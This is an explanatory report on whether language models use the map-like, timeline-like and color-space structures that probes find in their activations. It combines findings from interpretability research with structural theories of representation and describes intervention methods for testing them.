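# Testing whether language models use their internal maps, timelines and color spaces

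## Maps, timelines and color spaces inside language models

A language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues. For every word it processes, it computes long lists of numbers, and researchers have found that some of these lists form patterns that resemble how things are arranged in the world. The lists for place names are laid out roughly like a map, those for historical figures fall roughly in order of when the people died, and words for similar colors tend to get similar lists.

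Structural theories of representation, a family of views in the philosophy of mind, give such resemblances a central role. On these views, a street map represents a town partly because its marks are arranged like the streets and partly because people use that match to find their way. Artiga (2024), in *Understanding Structural Representations*, defines a structural representation, roughly, as a mechanism that uses a structural correspondence to accomplish some task. There is plenty of evidence for such correspondences in language models, but it is harder to find out whether the models use them.

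### How a language model computes

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words, numerals or punctuation marks. Given "The cat sat on the", an example from Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), it assigns a probability to every token that might come next, including "mat", "banana" and "aardvark". To write text, the program picks a fairly probable token, adds it to the end and runs the model again. In the main phase of training, engineers repeatedly feed the model existing text, compare its predictions with the tokens that actually follow, and adjust its parameters (its internal settings) slightly to improve its predictions. They don't give it a map, so if the model ends up with information about where Berlin is, that is because such information helps to predict text.

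Each token starts as a list of numbers, called its embedding, that depends only on that token. The list then passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, a small network processes the result, and both add their output to the list. Researchers call this running list the residual stream and its value at one token and layer an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the activation at the final token into probabilities for the next token.

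In the Llama-2 models, which Meta released in 2023, an activation holds between 4,096 and 8,192 numbers. These numbers fix a point in a space with that many dimensions, just as two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper. A direction in this space is a list of weights w, as long as the activation a, and the position of a along that direction is the sum w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ and so on. If cities farther north reliably get a higher sum, then latitude varies along that direction. Location on a map needs two directions, and a small set of directions defines a subspace.

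### Structural correspondence

In a toy model with only two numbers per activation, the activations might be (0, 0) for Lisbon, (1, 1) for Madrid, (4, 3) for Paris and (7, 2) for Berlin. Pythagoras's theorem gives the distance between any two of them. Madrid and Paris differ by 3 in the first number and 2 in the second, so they are √(9 + 4) ≈ 3.61 apart.

| Pair | Distance on the ground (km, rounded) | Distance between internal points |
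|---|---|---|
| Lisbon–Madrid | 500 | 1.41 |
| Paris–Berlin | 880 | 3.16 |
| Madrid–Paris | 1,050 | 3.61 |
| Lisbon–Paris | 1,450 | 5.00 |
| Madrid–Berlin | 1,870 | 6.08 |
| Lisbon–Berlin | 2,310 | 7.28 |

Both columns rise from top to bottom, so in all fifteen comparisons between two of the six distances, the pair of cities farther apart on the ground is also farther apart inside the miniature model. The model keeps the order of the distances but not their proportions, since one internal unit covers about 350 km between Lisbon and Madrid and about 280 km between Paris and Berlin. Swapping the points for Madrid and Berlin would break the order too, because Lisbon would then be 7.28 units from Madrid, its nearest neighbor on the ground, and 1.41 from Berlin.

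Artiga states the general definition for a set of internal states with a relation V among them and a set of outside items with a relation H among them. There is a structural correspondence if some function f maps the states onto the items so that, for any two states, V(v₁, v₂) holds exactly when H(f(v₁), f(v₂)) holds. In the example, f maps (0, 0) to Lisbon, (1, 1) to Madrid and so on. The relation in that example takes four terms ("these two lie closer together than those two"), and the definition extends naturally to such cases. When f is also one-to-one, the correspondence is an isomorphism. Real models only approximate an exact correspondence, so researchers measure how close the match is.

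### Places and dates

Earlier work had recovered rough coordinates for a few hundred well-known cities from statistics about which words occur together. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) worked on a much larger scale and aimed to extract "an actual map of the world" from a language model. They collected six sets of names, ran each name through the model, and saved the activation at the name's last token in every layer.

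Then they fitted a probe, a simple function, separate from the model, that predicts a property from the model's activations. Their probe was linear, so fitting it meant finding one direction for latitude and one for longitude, or a single direction for time. The fitting procedure looks for the weights W that minimize ‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖², where A is the table of activations, with one row per name, and Y holds the true coordinates. The first term is the prediction error. The second penalizes large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to memorize its examples.

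Gurnee and Tegmark used Llama-2 and an older family of models called Pythia as their developers had released them, and fitted only the probe. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) mistakenly describes the models as trained on a tailored dataset of places and events. The results below are for the largest Llama-2 model, 60 percent of the way up its layers, on names not used to fit the probe. R² is the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. An R² of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

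| Names | Number of names | Property | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | Latitude, longitude | 0.911 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | Latitude, longitude | 0.864 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | Latitude, longitude | 0.359 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | Year of death | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | Release date | 0.885 |
| *New York Times* headlines | 28,389 | Publication date | 0.746 |

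Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then leveled off. It was higher in larger models. A nonlinear probe barely improved on the linear one (0.926 for places worldwide). Prompting the model for a place's coordinates made little difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered accuracy considerably.

Gurnee and Tegmark themselves raise an alternative explanation. The activations may record only which country a place is in, with a separate direction for each country. A probe could then weight each country's direction by that country's coordinates, which would put every town in the middle of its country. The R² would be high even though the geography came from the coordinates used to fit the probe.

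To check whether the model itself has the layout, Gurnee and Tegmark withheld whole countries when fitting the probes. They measured error as the share of places whose predicted positions lay closer to the target's true location than the target's own prediction did, so chance is 0.5. For the largest model, withholding a country raised the error from 0.071 to 0.164, which is still far better than chance. The probes tended to get a missing country's relative position right and its absolute position wrong. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has the layout, and they concede that a hierarchy of regional memberships could produce the same pattern. Withholding a century had less effect on the timeline, raising the error for historical figures only from 0.115 to 0.119.

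### Colors

Two years earlier, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) made a similar comparison for color in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* They studied BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, which are small by present standards and learned by filling in hidden words or spotting replaced ones. Abdou and colleagues compared the models' internal structure with CIELAB, a coordinate system for perceived color whose axes run from dark to light, green to red and blue to yellow. Distances in CIELAB reflect how different two colors look to people. To place each color word in CIELAB, they averaged the coordinates of the chips given that name in a survey where 51 people had each named 330 color chips.

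Abdou and colleagues put the color terms into identical sentence frames ("the … is red", "I have a red …") and averaged the resulting activations. For the 18 most common terms, they ranked every pair by similarity inside the model and in CIELAB, then compared the two rankings, as in the four-city table. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when every comparison agrees, as with the four cities, and 0 when agreements and disagreements balance. BERT's best layer reached 0.24 and ELECTRA's 0.23. Ties aside, 0.24 means that about 62 percent of the comparisons agree. The resemblance is faint, but no significant correlation remained when they shuffled the colors among the words.

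They also fitted linear maps from activations to CIELAB coordinates. They scored each map by the variance it explained minus the variance a map could explain after the shuffle. The best layers scored 0.76 for BERT and 0.78 for ELECTRA.

Most of this resemblance can be obtained from word statistics without a language model. One baseline, FastText, is an older method that gives every word a single fixed list of numbers. It got a τ of 0.23 and a linear score of 0.72. Another baseline, counts of which words occur near which, got linear scores of 0.70 to 0.72. BERT and ELECTRA added almost nothing on the ordering measure.

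Researchers have since probed newer systems. *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that probes recover real-world locations much better from image models trained with text than from models trained on images alone. In *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three recent open models further on descriptions of Airbnb listings in Los Angeles and London, then tested them on locations from the training data and in withheld districts. Coordinates written as text worked best for recalling the known locations, but a continuous numerical encoding worked better in the withheld districts, so good recall of places need not come from anything like a map.

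### Why resemblance is not enough

A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that any later layer uses it. Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge this limitation of their own probes. They also altered a few individual neurons as a first attempt to test whether the model uses the information.

Goldstein and Levinstein explain the gap with Othello-GPT, a small model trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes predicted from its activations whether each square was black, white or blank, with an error rate of 1.7 percent. But a powerful enough probe could succeed even if the model had no internal board. If the activations contained only a record of the moves so far, the probe could learn the rules of Othello during its own training and compute the board from the moves.

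Researchers like linear probes partly because they are simple, but a linear probe can succeed even on a network that has learned nothing. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) ran pairs of numbers through an untrained network with random weights. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered both numbers almost perfectly, as well as it did from a trained network. With enough random features, a linear probe can recover nearly any smooth function of the input. Their experiments on real systems used vision models, but the argument applies to other networks, including language models.

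The random-network result probably does not explain away the world map. A random network can only expose what its input already contains, and the letters of "Lisbon" contain little about longitude, so the model must have learned most of the geography in training. But the result does undermine the inference that the model organizes geography as a map because a linear probe can read a map from it.

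An older worry underlies these technical ones. Bertrand Russell argued that we can know only the structure of the external world. Newman (1928) replied in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* that this would be to know almost nothing, because one can find relations with any structure among the things in any large enough collection.

The four cities are enough to prove this. Suppose we scramble the internal points, so that (7, 2) now goes with Lisbon, (0, 0) with Madrid, (1, 1) with Paris and (4, 3) with Berlin. Among the cities, the relation "less than 1,000 km apart" holds only for Lisbon and Madrid and for Paris and Berlin. We can define a relation among the points that holds only between (7, 2) and (0, 0) and between (1, 1) and (4, 3). The two relations correspond perfectly, and we could define a relation that does so under any other scramble. The correspondence therefore shows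 only that there are at least four points.

Newman thought it hopeless in general to rule out such a relation as artificial, because once the things have names it is easy to construct relations that are trivial without being mere lists of pairs. His remedy was to name a definite relation first and then ask what structure it has. Li, Karamolegkou and colleagues (2023), in *Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural Response Measurements*, defend comparisons of language models with brain scans in this way, by pointing out that they had specified the relation, namely which words are nearest neighbors. The same defense applies to the findings on places and colors. Abdou and colleagues chose their similarity measure without fitting it to the colors, and Gurnee and Tegmark required positions along a straight line and tested them on new names, so neither result is trivial in Newman's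 sense.

Still, a space of several thousand dimensions contains many definite relations, such as distances, angles and positions along any number of directions. An investigator can find one that matches a map, but the model's later layers may respond to quite different ones. This is why Williams considers structural correspondences easy to find and does not infer representation from them without evidence that the system uses them.

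Evidence that a model uses its internal map has to come from interfering with the model. Suppose we ask the miniature model which of the other three capitals is nearest to Berlin, and it answers Paris. We then run it again, but partway through we move Berlin's activation from (7, 2) to (2, 0), which is closer to Madrid's point than to any other. If the later layers use the distances between points, the answer should change to Madrid. If the answer is still Paris, the resemblance to a map may be real but play no part in the answer. We can test a year on a timeline or a color in a color space the same way, by changing its internal position and checking whether the answers change as the resemblance predicts.

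## What has to be shown

If moving Berlin's internal point changed the model's answer from Paris to Madrid, we would know that the later layers read something from that point, but not yet that they use a map. Structural theorists have worked out what else a system must do to use one. They mostly had brains and paper maps in mind, but most of their conditions also apply to language models.

### Reasoning with a stand-in

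The philosopher Chris Swoyer coined the term "surrogative reasoning" for thinking about a representation to learn about the thing it represents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* gives the example of learning about a patient's bones from an X-ray. Shea (2013), in *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement*, gives a simpler example, a music class where each parent has brought one child and the pairs sit in a circle. The children sit in the same order as their parents, so we can find out which parent is to the right of a given parent by checking which child is to the right of that parent's child. This works because the two orders match and somebody looks at the order of the children.

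A brain or a computer has nobody inside to look at its maps. Robert Cummins, another defender of structural views, imagined a driverless car steered by a card that nobody reads. A pin sits in a slot that runs along the card, and the pin's sideways position steers the wheels. As the car rolls forward, its rear axle pulls the card along. The car reaches the end of the track without hitting the walls if the bends in the slot match the bends in the track, but it crashes if the card is for a different track.

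*The many problems with S-representation (and how to solve them)* (Lee and Calder, 2023) quotes O'Brien and Opie's definition of structural resemblance, which counts only "physical relations" among the internal parts. This restriction helps exclude relations that exist only on an observer's list, which were the source of Newman's objection.

William Ramsey adds what he calls the job description challenge. We call hearts pumps because they move fluid by mechanical action, as ordinary pumps do. Similarly, an internal structure counts as a representation if it works the way maps and models do. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) quotes Ramsey's complaint that people who study neural networks now apply the word "representation" to almost anything between input and output. The result, he says, is a "causally relevant to the processing theory of mind". If he is right, showing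 that an activation affects an answer does little to show that the activation is a representation.

Lee and Calder sum up the stronger standard in three parts: a system has a task, the outcome depends on a component that resembles things relevant to the task, and success depends on how close the resemblance is. They also require that the system can use the component when the thing it stands for is absent, and that it can detect and correct a mismatch. Language models routinely work with absent places. It is less clear that a trained model can correct a faulty map, because its parameters stay the same however often it gets a place wrong. Experiments that shift a model's activations don't settle this, so even perfect results would leave open whether the model meets the correction requirement.

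### Place cells and colored neurons

The standard example of an internal map comes from the hippocampus, a part of the brain that rats rely on to navigate. It contains neurons called place cells, each of which fires when the rat is in one particular spot. These cells are a candidate for a map, rather than just a set of labels for spots, because cells for neighboring spots excite one another and so tend to fire together.

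When a rat is resting or planning a route, its place cells can fire in sequences that trace paths it might take. According to several models of route planning, the brain uses these sequences to find the shortest way to a goal. The shortest chain of cells corresponds to the shortest route because the links between cells reflect the distances between places.

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, propose a thought experiment about this map. We put a rat in a maze it already knows and distort the links between its place cells so that they match the maze less and less well. If the rat relies on the match, it should get worse at finding food in proportion to the distortion. The thought experiment gives "using the match" a definite meaning.

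In other cases, a match exists but nothing uses it. Nicholas Shea, who has done the most to develop this condition, argues in *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation* (2014) that an isomorphism can help determine what something represents only if it is used, and hence usable. He asks us to suppose that neurons differ slightly in color. Someone's neurons, ranked from palest to darkest, might happen to line up with the trees outside the window, ranked from shortest to tallest. But no process in the brain takes differences in color between neurons as input, so the neurons' colors don't represent the trees.

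### Causal sensitivity and success relevance

Building on Shea's work, Williams divides exploitation into two conditions. The first, causal sensitivity, means that later processing responds to the relations among the internal states. The colored neurons fail this condition. The second, success relevance, means that the system's performance depends on how well the internal structure matches the external one.

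Williams uses a frog to show that a system can meet the causal sensitivity condition but fail the success relevance condition. By chance, the distances among activity patterns in the frog's brain might match the distances among asteroids in a remote galaxy. The frog's brain may well be sensitive to the distances among its own patterns. But asteroids are irrelevant to catching flies, so the match can't explain why the frog succeeds.

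Causal sensitivity requires more than a change in behavior when a state is changed, though the two are easy to confuse. Experimenters can show such a change without any structure being involved. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe experiments in which erasing the information about whether a noun was singular or plural made a model worse at choosing the matching verb. The model evidently used that information, but singular and plural are only two categories, so they have no layout for the model to use.

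Goldstein and Levinstein give a deliberately oversimplified example from Othello. A number inside the model is 1 when a square is black, 0 when it is blank and −1 when it is white. If we change the number by hand and the model's moves change to match, that is strong evidence that the model uses the number to keep track of the square. But any three different codes would have worked as well. Blank is exactly halfway between black and white on this scale, and nothing in the game depends on that.

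Williams finds better evidence of sensitivity to a relation in an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick. When they asked a model for the capital of Poland, certain layers added a particular list of numbers to the activation, and the answer changed from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When they added the same list while the model was processing other countries, "China" became "Beijing" and "Somalia" became "Mogadishu". Often the change only moved the right capital up the ranking of possible answers, and in 37 percent of cases it had no effect. Still, if the model stored each country's capital separately, there would be no reason for one list to work for so many countries. Williams speculates that models compute the offset from France to Paris and apply it to Poland, but warns that sensitivity to offsets doesn't guarantee sensitivity to distances, so each kind of relation needs its own test.

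### A table of separate labels

A program could answer questions about cities from a lookup table in which each city has a label and each label has a row of answers. The label for Madrid would lead to "Spain" and the label for Naples to "Italy". Replacing Madrid's label with the one for Naples would make the program say that Madrid is in Italy. That result alone doesn't show that the program uses an internal map, because the labels could be random numbers, and no relation between them affects the answers.

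Gładziejewski and Miłkowski find the same thing in an ordinary thermostat. It contains a metal strip that bends with the temperature and switches the heating. The strip's possible shapes correspond to the possible temperatures, since its shape at 33 °C is closer to its shape at 34 °C than to its shape at 17 °C. If we rebuilt the thermostat so that at 33 °C the strip took a shape closer to the one for 17 °C, it would work as before, as long as the new shape still set the heating correctly for 33 °C. The order of the shapes therefore has no effect on how well the thermostat works. The difference between having such an order and using it matters a good deal to some philosophers. Artiga notes that they use structural representation to oppose liberal views, which count even firing patterns in the eye's light receptors as representations.

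A third kind of system falls between the lookup table and the map. Honeybees tell each other where nectar is by dancing, and the more they waggle, the farther away it is. Shea (2023) compares the dance to a bath thermometer that turns redder as the water gets hotter, and to neurons that fire faster the more objects an animal sees. All of these vary systematically with what they stand for, and a bee could respond correctly to a dance that no bee had danced before. But a bee follows one dance at a time and doesn't compare dances. Replying to critics, Shea accepts that such systematic responses are useful in a broad sense, but denies that they make the relation between two representations carry content of its own. For the relation to carry content, the system needs something like the rat's place cells, where the links between cells guide the choice of route.

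### Does the resemblance do any work?

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski raise an objection to their own view. The only way to change how well the rat's map matches the maze is to change the map or the maze, so one could say that the state of the rat's brain causes its behavior and leave out the resemblance. The objection is at least as serious for a language model, because its later layers receive lists of numbers and no step in the computation measures how well those numbers match Europe.

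They reply by separating what a system does from how well it does it. The rat's brain determines which way it turns, but whether it finds the food also depends on the maze. If we changed the rat's internal map and the maze together, the rat would take different turns but find the food as often as before.

They put this in terms of James Woodward's theory of causation. Roughly, X causes Y if there are circumstances in which changing X, and no other variable, would change Y. Woodward also wants the connection to be systematic, so that we can say which values of X go with which values of Y, and stable when the background changes. The connection between the layout of the rat's map and the rat's success is neither systematic nor stable, because the same layout brings success in one maze and failure in another. Success is systematically and stably connected to how well the map matches the maze,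 at least within limits, since past a certain point the drawbacks of extra detail outweigh its benefits.

The reply suggests an experiment on language models. Suppose a model's internal map places Seville correctly but Valencia 5° too far west, and we shift both cities 5° east by adding the same list of numbers to each one's activation. If the model relies on its map, its answers about Valencia should get better and its answers about Seville should get worse. The added numbers are the same for both cities, so they can't by themselves explain the opposite results, but the difference can be explained by the map now matching Valencia's real location and no longer matching Seville's.

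None of this gives the resemblance a causal effect beyond that of the numbers. A critic can accept the reply and still insist that the numbers produce the answer. The remaining dispute is mostly about what to call a cause, and either way the practical advice is to measure how accurate the answers are, as well as whether they change.

Yetman thinks that tying representation to success goes too far. Someone with a good map of Toronto who lines it up backwards with the compass will reliably get lost, but it would be odd to conclude that they have no map. Yetman instead requires the state to enable robust behavior, meaning behavior that survives small changes in the surroundings. This seems right about the Toronto case, and it matters for experiments because a model might read its internal map faithfully and then swap the words "east" and "west". Its accuracy would be terrible, but its wrong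 answers would follow a pattern that only the map could explain. So a test should look at the pattern of the answers separately from their accuracy.

Harding's criteria, which she devised specifically for language models, are easier to meet. A state represents a property if it carries information about the property, the model uses that information, and the state can misrepresent the property. Probes address the first criterion. Williams reports that Harding tests for use by checking whether changing the state "degrades performance". She is mainly concerned with information, so a lookup table could satisfy all three criteria, because its labels carry information about cities, the program uses them, and Madrid can end up with the wrong label. The misrepresentation criterion is still useful here because it calls for a specific error. If we move Madrid's state to where Naples belongs, the model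 should respond as if Madrid were where Naples is, and it is not enough for its answer to change in some other way.

### Five predictions

Together, these conditions let us predict what should happen when we move an internal state. The five predictions below are this report's own, as is their use as a scale for grading experiments.

Suppose a probe has found the direction along which longitude varies inside a model. Naples, Thessaloniki, Ankara and Baku lie within about half a degree of Madrid's latitude, and are 18°, 27°, 37° and 54° farther east. We ask the model which country Madrid is in and, as it processes the question, shift its activation for Madrid along the probe's direction, toward the east.

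The weakest prediction is that a push will change the answer, or at least make "Spain" less probable. If no push has any effect, the later layers probably don't use that direction to answer this question. But an effect alone is weak evidence that they do, since damaging the activation could also produce one.

The next prediction is that the model's answer will match the place Madrid is moved to. Pushing Madrid 18° east on the model's internal map puts it at the longitude of Naples, so the model should answer "Italy". Answering "France" or gibberish would contradict the prediction.

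As the push grows, the answers should also run through Italy, Greece, Turkey and Azerbaijan in that order, perhaps with Albania and Armenia on the way. If Turkey came up before Italy, the model would be using something other than longitude, or using longitude in a very strange way.

Distance is a stricter test than order, because a model can put places in the right order but space them wrongly. If we ask for Madrid's longitude, an eastward push of 9° should change the answer to about 5° east, and a push of 18° should change it to about 14° east.

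The last prediction, transfer, is that the same pushes, without any new adjustment, should change the answers to other questions that depend on longitude. The Earth turns 15° an hour, so after an eastward push of 30°, the model's answer for when the sun is highest over Madrid should be two hours earlier in universal time. Its answers should also place Madrid east of Vienna instead of west.

A lookup table's performance depends on how it handles an activation that matches none of its labels. A strict table returns nothing, while a looser one uses the row for the nearest label.

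| Prediction | Strict table | Table that uses the nearest label |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | Passes | Passes |
| Target | Passes if the new activation is exactly the label for Naples | Passes if the label for Naples, or another Italian place, is nearest |
| Order | Fails, because positions between labels have no row | Passes if the labels lie in map order |
| Distance | Fails | Passes roughly, if the labels form an accurate and crowded map |
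| Transfer | Passes if the new activation is exactly another city's label | Passes roughly, under the same conditions as for distance |

Transfer is therefore poor evidence when the experimenter has replaced one city's whole activation with another's, such as Naples's, because a lookup table would also have every answer about Naples in the same row. It is stronger evidence when the activation has been moved to a place with no city, such as the sea off Minorca, for which the table would have no row.

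Even then, graded answers about Madrid could come from something like the bee dance. A prompt that names only Madrid puts only one city on the map, and the later layers may use its longitude alone. The prompt has to name two cities to test whether those layers respond to the relation between them. If the model answers "Is Madrid east of Vienna?" by comparing positions, then moving Madrid 30° east on the model's map should have the same effect as moving Vienna 30° west, and moving both 30° east should not change the answer. Some researchers may count something as a map or timeline even if the later layers only use positions one at a time, but on Shea's view that isn't enough for a structural representation.

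The nearest-label table is harder to rule out. With thousands of places laid out like a map, it could come close to passing all five predictions. It would be sensitive to distances between activations, since those determine which row it uses. But when nobody intervenes on the activations, each city has exactly its own label. We could shuffle all the labels and change the table to match, and the program would answer ordinary questions as well as before, like the rebuilt thermostat. Its success on those questions therefore doesn't depend on the resemblance between its labels and Europe. This is why we require success relevance in addition to the five predictions.

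Moving cities that the model has misplaced can show whether it relies on the table or the map. If Valencia's usual label is 5° too far west, a model that relies on the table still answers questions about Valencia best with that label, so moving the city to its true position can't improve the answers and may make them worse. If the model relies on its map, the same move should make the answers more accurate. Moving a city like Seville, which is already in the right place, makes the answers worse in both cases, so an experiment that moves only well-placed cities can't distinguish the table from the map.

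## Finding the structure and choosing how to change it

In a miniature model that represents each city with two numbers, moving Valencia 5° east is simple arithmetic. In a real model, we first have to find which combinations of several thousand numbers carry longitude. Then we have to decide how to change them, at what point in the computation, and by how much. Each of these choices limits what the result can show.

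### Fitting lines and curves

The usual starting point is a linear probe like the ones Gurnee and Tegmark fitted to places and dates. A probe for longitude consists of a direction w and a constant b, chosen so that w·h + b approximates the longitude of a place with activation h. One direction is enough for longitude within Europe but not for the days of the week, because a straight line can't put every day next to both the day before it and the day after it.

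Principal component analysis finds directions in the activations without using labels. The first component is the direction along which the activations vary most, the second is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. A probe fitted to only the first few components has fewer ways to fit noise. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, used this method on prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They kept five components and fitted a linear probe to predict cos(2πd/7) and sin(2πd/7) from them, where d numbers the days. These targets lie on a circle, so fitting the probe searches for a plane in which the days form a ring.

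Such a probe has five adjustable weights per output and only seven days to fit, so it could turn almost any arrangement of the days into a rough ring. But the ring was visible in the first two components at many layers before anyone fitted a probe.

Another approach is to draw a curve through average activations. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, asked Llama 3.1 8B questions like "What day is four days after Monday?" They reduced the activations to 64 principal components and averaged them over all prompts with the same correct answer, which removes much of what differs between those prompts. Then they joined the averages with a cubic spline, a smooth curve built from cubic pieces. For weekdays and months, the curve forms a closed loop, and the angles of the averages in the first two components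 determine their order. For letters and ages, the curve has two ends, and the experimenters supplied the order.

Researchers call such a curve or surface a manifold. Its shape between two averages is a guess. Engels and colleagues offer some support for the guess. In one of their models, phrases like "very early on Tuesday" produced activations partway toward Monday.

### The Manifold Probe

Averages work less well for release dates, which are continuous, and a plain probe only finds the direction along which the year itself increases. In *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, Modell (2026) presents the Manifold Probe, which finds the curve without averaging year by year. It assumes that an activation is a sum, x = φ(z) + η, where φ(z) depends only on the year z and traces a curve as z changes, and η is everything else.

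In its first stage, the method looks for functions of the year that a linear probe can predict well. It chooses a function f, a direction w and a constant b to minimize

Σ (f(zᵢ) − w·xᵢ − b)² + λ₁‖w‖² + λ₂ ∫ f″(z)² dz.

The first two terms are the prediction error and weight penalty of an ordinary probe, except that the prediction target can now vary too. The third penalizes bends in f, which could otherwise fit noise. Modell also requires f to have an average of 0 and a mean square of 1, because otherwise the best solution would be f = 0 and w = 0, which has no error. After finding one function, the method finds the next best one that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

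The second stage does the reverse and predicts activations from the functions. For each function fₖ, it finds the vector uₖ that minimizes Σ‖xᵢ − uₖfₖ(zᵢ) − c‖², where c is a constant vector. The curve is then φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + …. If f₁ rises steadily with the year and f₂ is high at both ends and low in the middle, the curve is shaped like a U.

Modell fitted the probe to Gurnee and Tegmark's songs, films and books, and warns that large models may need tens of thousands of examples. The method also assumes that the year is independent of everything else the activation represents. If the newer works were more often films, the curve would partly reflect the difference between songs and films.

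### Reading and writing

The Manifold Probe produces two vectors for each function, w for reading it and u for writing it, and they usually point in different directions. Suppose a model stores a city's longitude e and its fame k in an activation made of two numbers. Each unit of longitude adds (1, 0) to the activation and each unit of fame adds (1, 1), so the activation is (e + k, k). To read the longitude, we subtract the second number from the first, so the reading direction is (1, −1). To change only the longitude, we move the activation along (1, 0), which is the writing direction.

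If we instead move the activation along the reading direction, by adding (½, −½), the probe's reading rises by one unit, as intended. But the new activation corresponds to a city one unit farther east and half a unit less famous. If the model's answer changes, we can't tell whether longitude or fame caused the change.

In Modell's solution, the writing vector is u = Xᵀf/n and the reading vector is w = (XᵀX + λ₁I)⁻¹Xᵀf, where X is the table of n activations, measured from their average, and f is the column of function values. The inverse matrix in w turns it away from directions in which the activations vary for other reasons. The two vectors point the same way if the activations vary equally in all directions, which they generally don't. A weakness of the writing vector is that it includes whatever tends to accompany the property in the data. If eastern cities on the list were less famous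 on average, using u to move a city east would also lower its fame.

### Distributed alignment search

Experimenters fit probes and curves to the activations and labels, then check whether the structure they found affects the network's answers. Distributed alignment search uses the answers during the search itself. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) start from a causal model, which is a short, explicit account of how the network might reach its answer, such as "add the number of months to the starting month". They run the network on one prompt while replacing part of its internal state with the corresponding part from another prompt. If that part holds the starting month, the causal model predicts what the new answer should be.

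Their toy example shows why replacing a subspace is better than replacing individual numbers. A tiny network should answer "true" only if both inputs are 1. It rotates the inputs by 20°, so that h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂, and answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8. The sum is 1.88 for inputs (1, 1) and 0.60 for (0, 1), so the network answers correctly in both cases.

Suppose we run the network on (0, 1) but take h₁ from the run on (1, 1). The sum is only 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network outputs "false". If h₁ alone held the first input, the network would output "true", because both inputs would then be 1. If we instead rotate the pairs from both runs back by 20°, take the first coordinate from the (1, 1) run and rotate forward again, the sum is 1.88 and the output is "true". The rotation is needed because the first input is spread over both numbers in the pair.

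In a large network, nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search starts with an arbitrary rotation, makes many replacements, compares the network's answers with the causal model's predictions, and adjusts the rotation to reduce the mismatch. The network's parameters stay fixed. The experimenter still has to choose the layer and the size of the subspace, although *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version that learns the size.

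The search optimizes the same effect that the test measures, so only results on new prompts count, and even those can mislead. The method also doesn't require the subspace to have any particular layout. Twelve random labels for the months would work as well as a circle. Of the five predictions, a success therefore establishes those about effect and target, but not those about order or distance.

Searching further inside a subspace can show what it stores. Geiger and colleagues trained BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and found a subspace that behaved perfectly as a record of whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". A second search split that subspace almost perfectly into two parts that stored the two words separately. In a network trained to compare pairs of objects, the subspace for "these two are the same" did not split into records of the objects,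 so this network, unlike BERT, had stored the relation itself.

### Ways of changing an activation

Ablation removes the information in the subspace by setting the activation's coordinates there to their average values. Let R be a matrix whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. Then Rᵀh gives the coordinates of an activation h within the subspace, and multiplying by R turns coordinates back into a full-length vector. Ablation replaces the original activation h_o with h_o − R(Rᵀh_o − Rᵀh̄), where h̄ is the average activation. If the answers get worse, the model probably needed something in the subspace. But ablation doesn't predict a particular new answer, so it can test only the first of the five predictions.

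Patching supplies a particular new value. The crudest version replaces the whole activation with h_c, the one from another prompt, along with everything else that prompt put there. Patching within a subspace is more selective:

h = h_o + R(Rᵀh_c − Rᵀh_o).

The expression in brackets is the difference between the two prompts' coordinates in the subspace. The patch leaves everything at right angles to the subspace unchanged. For example, if the first two numbers of an activation form the map, patching Madrid's (1, 1, 9) into Berlin's (7, 2, 5) gives (1, 1, 5). Patching the whole activation is still a useful benchmark, because if a subspace patch has nearly the same effect, it has probably captured most of what matters at that point.

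Engels and colleagues used a variant that copies nothing from a second prompt. They inserted the ideal point for the new day on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average:

h = h̄ + WᵀP⁺(circle(d′) − PWh̄).

W reduces the activation to five components, P is their circular probe, P⁺ reverses the probe as nearly as possible, and d′ is the new day. They averaged out the rest of the activation because it may also hold copies of the original day, which could override the change. A success therefore shows only that the circle is sufficient to produce the answer. When those copies are intact, the model might rely on them instead.

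Additive steering changes the original activation h_o to h = h_o + αv, where α sets the strength. The vector v is often the difference between two averages, such as the average activation for Thursday minus the one for Monday. Modell instead adds αφ(z), where φ(z) is the point on the fitted curve for the target year. This doesn't subtract the work's original year, so α has to be large enough for the target year to outweigh it.

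Gradient edits work through a probe. If the probe's reading is p(h) and we want it to be t, we compute how (p(h) − t)² depends on each number in h, take a small step that reduces it, and repeat. With a linear probe every step runs along w, and the edit ends at

h = h_o + (t − w·h_o − b) w/‖w‖².

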